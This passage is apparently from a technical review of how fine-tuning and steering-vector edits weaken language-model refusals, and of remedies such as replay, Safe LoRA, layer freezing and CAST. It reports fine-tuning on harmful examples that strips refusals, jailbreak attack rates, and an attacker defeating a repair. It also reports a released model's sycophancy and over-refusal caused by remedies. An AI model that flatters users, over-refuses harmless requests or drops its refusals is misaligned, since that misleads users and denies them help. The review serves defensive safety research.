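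The automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In OpenAI's A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That result was almost bound to be misleading, because sycophantic replies please users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' positive response. None of its required pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

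Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to take testers' impressions more seriously. The new tests can catch a repeat of this failure, but people who talk to a model at length may notice changes that nobody has thought to measure.

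## Whether side effects can be predicted, prevented or repaired

Developers cannot test every behaviour that an edit might change, so it would help to predict which behaviours it will damage, train in a way that avoids the damage, or repair it afterwards. Researchers have made some progress on all three, but every remedy makes the edit more expensive, and developers chose these edits largely because they were cheap.

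### Forecasting the effects of a steering vector

Ong and colleagues made the broadest measurement of what steering disturbs, using Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a vector for each of 67 behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed their own target. The researchers ran each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, with four replies at each strength, and had another model score every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours they calculated

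side effect = (slope of the score against steering strength) × (width of the range of strengths)

Steering one behaviour significantly changed the other in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions moved scores by only about 0.007. The largest change on Gemma-3-4B was over one point and occurred when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model volunteer more suggestions. About 64% of the variation came from a single pattern, in which vectors made replies either more elaborate or terser. All of these scores depend on the judging model, and a human rater closely matched its ranking of replies on only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

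Similarity scores, such as the cosine similarity between two vectors, can't fully predict side effects because they are symmetric. They give the same number for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A, but the real effects often differ. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases.

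Suppose the two effects are +0.3 and −0.2. A symmetric score gives the same prediction for both, so the predicted sign is wrong for at least one of them. The best single prediction, +0.05, is off by 0.25 in each case.

This can't be the main reason similarity predicts side effects so poorly. One wrong sign in every opposite pair would make only 9% to 13% of the signs wrong, so a symmetric score could in principle get about nine in ten right. But the best similarity score explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Which version was best also differed between models, and a developer could identify it only after measuring the effects it was supposed to predict.

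Similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a predictor, since vectors that pointed more towards refusal did not reliably make these models refuse more. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* found that the same similarity explained most of the variation in attack success on five of six models. That result came from a jailbreak template, whereas Ong and colleagues used ordinary and borderline requests. The findings may differ because the refusal direction matters mainly when a jailbreak has already brought the model close to complying. Either way, a low similarity is poor evidence that a vector is safe.

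Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the two behaviours differently. From 1,288 to 2,039 replies by the unsteered model, they trained a probe r_B, which estimates the score for behaviour B from activations a few layers above the steering layer. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts those later activations from the earlier ones. The forecast is

effect of steering A on B ∝ (Wv_A) · r_B

where v_A is the steering vector for A. Swapping A and B gives a different number, because a behaviour's vector and its probe are different directions.

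The researchers flagged the 10% of cases with the largest predicted effects, and the forecast got the sign right in 68% to 78% of them. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right in 50% to 58%. Plain cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of the cases it flagged, which is not a statistically significant difference from the forecast. The forecast has a clearer advantage in ranking all the side effects of a new vector, and it also covers behaviours that have no working vector.

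It is less useful for finding the largest effects. On average, the five behaviours it ranked highest included only one or two of those that changed most. A fixed list of the five behaviours that other vectors had disturbed most included two or three of them. Some behaviours are easy to disturb, so a developer should test them whatever the vector is for.

Measuring all 67 vectors took about 128,000 replies per model and, by Ong and colleagues' figures, roughly 180 to 210 hours on a single graphics processor. Measuring one vector takes 1,920 replies and about three hours, and the forecast needs a similar number of replies before it can predict anything. The forecast therefore saves work only for a developer choosing among many vectors. For a single vector, measuring the effects directly takes about as much work and is more reliable.

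### Replaying old safety examples

For edits that involve training, a common precaution is to replay old safety examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this on their sequences of three ordinary tasks, adding the same 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 new examples. Of the 500 safety examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired an alarming but harmless request with a helpful answer.

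A model can learn from such examples in two ways. It can copy the stored answers, or it can try to keep the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token. The training program minimises

loss = task loss + β × (loss on the stored answers) + α × (average squared difference from the original scores)

The model learns only to copy answers when α is zero, and only to match the original model when β is zero. This matching is closely related to a limit on KL divergence, but it compares the two models' scores before they are converted into probabilities.

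The table shows the results after all three tasks, averaged over three task orders. Attack success again refers to plain HarmBench requests, and the last two columns show how often the model refused harmless requests.

| Model | Training | Attack success | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on hard OR-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | no replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
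| | copying answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | matching scores | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | original model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | no replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | copying answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | matching scores | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| | both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Both kinds of replay prevented the damage, but copying answers also strengthened refusals well beyond their original level and made Mistral severely over-refuse. Matching kept each model close to its original behaviour, including its faults. Mistral still answered almost half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three quarters of the hardest harmless ones. Matching therefore suits a developer who was satisfied with the original model's refusals, while copying suits one who wants stronger refusals and can accept or correct the over-refusal.

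The mix of examples also matters. In the two orders tested, raising the share of harmless examples from 30% to 50% of the 500 lowered Mistral's refusal rate on the hard OR-Bench prompts by 11 to 15 points, but raised attack success by one to six points.

Replay increased the number of training steps by only about 10%, and the models learned the three tasks about as well as without it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also checked that the extra steps and different batches weren't responsible for the improvement. When they used the same schedule but kept the models from learning from the safety examples, attack success was 71.2% on Mistral and 41.7% on Llama, about the same as without replay.

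The replay experiments tested only one buffer size and one adapter rank. They also didn't include jailbreaks, so replay may be less effective against disguised requests than against plain ones.

The replay results suggest that preserving the refusal direction is a poor target for developers who want to protect refusals. On Mistral, the direction's cosine similarity with the original was almost the same after replay that copied answers (0.72) as after training without replay (0.74), yet attack success was 1.0% with copied answers and 69.6% without replay. Replay that matched scores preserved the direction almost perfectly, but attack success was still 46.7%.

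A KL divergence check avoids this problem by measuring the model's behaviour. The developer can compare the original and edited models on harmful requests and reject the edit if they differ too much. But this has the same limit as matching scores, because it uses the original model's behaviour as the standard. Also, no single threshold is known to be safe for every task.

### Projecting an update and simply shrinking it

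Other defences change the update after training. Safe LoRA, a published method, starts from the difference V between a matrix in the safety-trained model and the same matrix before that training. It then replaces the adapter's update ΔW with

CΔW, where C = VVᵀ divided by a constant

The product mainly keeps the part of the update that lies in directions safety training had changed. A threshold determines which matrices to treat. The method assumes that these directions are specifically related to safety, but Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt this.

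When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied Safe LoRA to their fine-tuned Llama models at one threshold, attack success fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while refusals of hard OR-Bench prompts rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The original model had an attack success rate of 5.8% and refused 72.4% of the hard prompts, so both figures moved a little over halfway back to their original values. This is what one would expect if the projection had undone about half of the fine-tuning, though they describe it as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal. On Mistral, the same threshold didn't help, and a stricter one, tested in a single order, brought attack success back almost exactly to its original level.

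A projection shrinks the update and changes its direction, and either change could restore refusals. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmful examples until it almost never refused, then applied a projection similar to Safe LoRA's. To separate the two effects, they also ran a control in which they scaled each original update down to the size of the projected one without changing its direction. In both cases, only 8% to 17% of the update's original size remained.

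The projection restored refusals to 88–96% of harmful requests after one ordinary training run and 80–94% after another, compared with 48–78% and 28–70% for shrinking alone. Lee and colleagues also tested two kinds of training run designed to defeat a different repair. On these, shrinking alone did exactly as well as the projection, and both restored refusals to 94–98% with one kind and 92–94% with the other.

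Without the control, the last two results would have looked like the method's greatest success. Any repair that shrinks an update needs this comparison, because a developer can always recover the original model's refusals by cancelling most of the edit. Such a repair also needs a test of whether the edit still has its intended effect. Lee and colleagues' training runs in this comparison had no useful task to preserve, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not measure task performance after projection.

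Lee and colleagues did run such a test for another repair, which uses singular value decomposition to find and remove the strongest directions of an update. They trained Llama on 100 examples, of which 5% to 35% were harmful and the rest were ordinary instructions. Removing the four strongest directions restored the refusal rate to between 98% and 100% in all nine runs.

With the smallest removal that was enough in each run, the model kept an average of 98% of its improvement at predicting the reference answers, but only 28% of its improvement in the answers it wrote, measured by their overlap with the references. The loss from the repair can therefore look small or large, depending on the measure.

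The repair's success also depended on how the model had been trained. When training used adapters on all the attention and MLP matrices and only harmful examples, removing the two strongest directions restored the refusal rate to 85% if training had made one pass through the data, but only to 34% if it had made eight. An attacker who knew about the repair could defeat it completely. Lee and colleagues tried to predict failures from how the update's strength was spread across directions, but they caught only three of 14.

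### Freezing the layers where refusal recovers

If refusal depended on a few layers, a developer could protect it by freezing their weights during fine-tuning. To find candidate layers, Lee and colleagues replaced the activations at one layer of models damaged by harmful training with those of the original model, for every token of the request and the reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals stayed near zero when they did this at layer 12 of 32 but largely returned when they did it at layer 15.

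Lee and colleagues' result complicates the idea that the damage lies mostly in the last layers. Guo and colleagues restored less when they replaced activations at earlier layers, but they did so only at the point where the reply begins. Lee and colleagues replaced the activations at every position, and the later layers then produced refusals even though their own weights had been altered. The later layers may therefore depend on damaged information from the words of the request. Guo and colleagues also trained their model differently, using ordinary examples and adjusting all the weights.

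Lee and colleagues then repeated the harmful training with Llama's first 18 layers frozen and, as a control, repeated it with the last 18 frozen instead. The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests, as a range over three training runs. The original model refused 92% to 96% of them.

| Training data | Nothing frozen | First 18 layers frozen | Last 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
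| 5 harmful examples | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 100 harmful examples | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| 100 examples, 5% harmful | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 100 examples, 15% harmful | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 100 examples, 35% harmful | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

Freezing layers worked well when only five harmful examples were present, and the control shows that it mattered which layers were frozen, as well as how many. With 5% harmful data, the model also learned most of the intended task. But most of the protection was gone at 15%, and with 100 harmful examples, freezing failed on all six models tested.

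The results varied at lower doses. With 25 harmful examples, freezing kept refusals at 95% or more on OLMo-2-7B but only partly preserved them on two other models. On a fourth, Yi-1.5-9B, the control worked nearly as well with ten examples, so the choice of layers made little difference there.

When Lee and colleagues searched again for the layer where refusals recovered in Llama, it had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. Training had suppressed refusal in a different way, through the layers it could still change. Training may therefore be able to destroy a behaviour through layers other than those where it can be restored.

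The refusal rates slightly understate the effect of freezing. With freezing, 30% of replies after training on 100 harmful examples contained no standard refusal phrase but were still rated safe by a safety classifier, compared with 7% without freezing. Many of these replies repeated the request and then said it was illegal or unethical.

Freezing is a reasonable precaution for a developer who is making an alignment edit and is worried about accidental contamination, such as a few harmful conversations in a large set of customer data, although filtering the data would address the cause. It doesn't defend against someone who chooses the data. Lee and colleagues tested it only with harmful examples, so it may not prevent the erosion that harmless data cause.

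### Repairing a steering vector

Steering leaves the weights alone, so a repair has to change the vector. Removing its component along the standard refusal direction had helped only a little in Li and Kasneci's experiments. Their alternative, called CAST, learns which direction r̂ to remove:

v* = v − (r̂ · v)r̂

They then scale v* back to the length of v, so the repaired vector is as strong as the original. This rules out weaker steering as the only reason the repair works.

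The direction r̂ comes from an optimisation over about 1,800 harmful prompts, 1,000 alarming but harmless ones and 800 to 900 that bring out the trait. The aim was to make refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry" at least as likely on harmful prompts as in the unsteered model, subject to two limits. On prompts about the trait, the KL divergence between the model's outputs under the repaired and original vectors had to stay small. On harmless prompts, refusal words had to become no more likely. When a trial direction exceeded a limit, the procedure gave that limit more weight.

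The table shows attack success at a steering strength of 1, averaged over three traits and over plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak. The last column compares how far the repaired and original vectors shifted the trait, averaged over steering in both directions.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Repaired vector | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% | 105% |
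| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 113% |

The repair also worked against three automated jailbreaks that Li and Kasneci had not used in the optimisation. On XSTest, it raised refusals of harmless requests by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. This is the best result so far for a repair that keeps an edit's intended effect. The repair also worked on a vector for shorter replies, which had raised average attack success on Qwen2.5-7B by 8.0 points. After the repair, attack success was 12.3 points below the unsteered level and the replies were still just as short.

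The repaired vectors still did some damage. Li and Kasneci report that they raised attack success by at most about five points when averaged over the three traits, but some individual increases were larger. On Llama at a steering strength of 1.5, the repaired vector for corrigibility raised one jailbreak's success rate by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 points for the original. The repair also did not recover lost capability. On Llama, the original vectors lowered GSM8K scores by 3.3 to 6.8 points, and the repaired ones lowered them by 3.9 to 7.2.

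Li and Kasneci's results only partly support their conclusion that the harmful part of a vector is separable from the useful part. If the repair had removed only the harmful part, attack success should have returned to its unsteered level, but on both Qwen models it fell below that. The optimisation rewards extra refusals, so the repaired vector may also be steering the model towards refusal. The two limits clearly reduce this effect. For one trait on Llama, removing the limit on harmless prompts raised false refusals by 13.2 points, and removing both limits raised them by 50.4 points.

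A useful control would be to add a little of the refusal direction to the original vector, with the amount chosen under the same two limits. If that worked equally well, a developer wouldn't need to find a harmful component.

Each vector needs its own repair. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for three traits and removed the result from a vector for sycophancy. The original sycophancy vector raised average attack success 10.6 points above the unsteered level, and this shared repair reduced the increase to 4.7 points. A repair learned for the sycophancy vector itself brought attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level. Finding a direction took about 90 minutes on one processor for the 7B and 8B models and about two hours on a newer one for the 14B model.

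### What to run before release, and what it costs

A developer would first need to compare the original and edited models on the same prompts and settings. The comparison should cover the intended trait, knowledge and reasoning, with some open-ended answers. It should also include at least 300 plain harmful requests, several kinds of jailbreak, and harmless requests that sound alarming. Finally, it should test behaviours that are easy to disturb, such as how much the model elaborates, even when they seem unrelated to the edit.

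If refusals have weakened, the developer can repeat a trained edit with replay or repair it with a few safety examples. For a steering vector, the developer can use a repair like Li and Kasneci's. The developer then has to rerun the tests and check especially for over-refusal, which nearly every remedy that restores refusals risks causing. The developer should also compare the repaired model with one that has a weaker version of the edit, to show that the remedy did more than cancel the edit. Because the order of edits affects the damage, the developer needs to repeat the tests after each edit.

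Measuring and repairing a steering vector's side effects takes far more computing than the edit itself. Ong and colleagues needed about 100 short prompts to compute a vector, but 1,920 full replies, each scored 67 times, to measure its effects. With a repair and a second measurement, the total is around eight hours on one processor for a model of 4 to 14 billion parameters, not counting automated jailbreaks, which try many prompts for each request.

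The ratio is smaller for adapters, since training one already takes some time and replay lengthens the training by only about a tenth. Checking for random variation takes longer, because the developer has to train and test the adapter several times.

Testing and repairing an edit still takes very little work compared with retraining a model. This work matters most to a developer who makes many edits, such as a separate vector for every customer, because each vector needs its own tests and, if it weakens refusals, its own repair.
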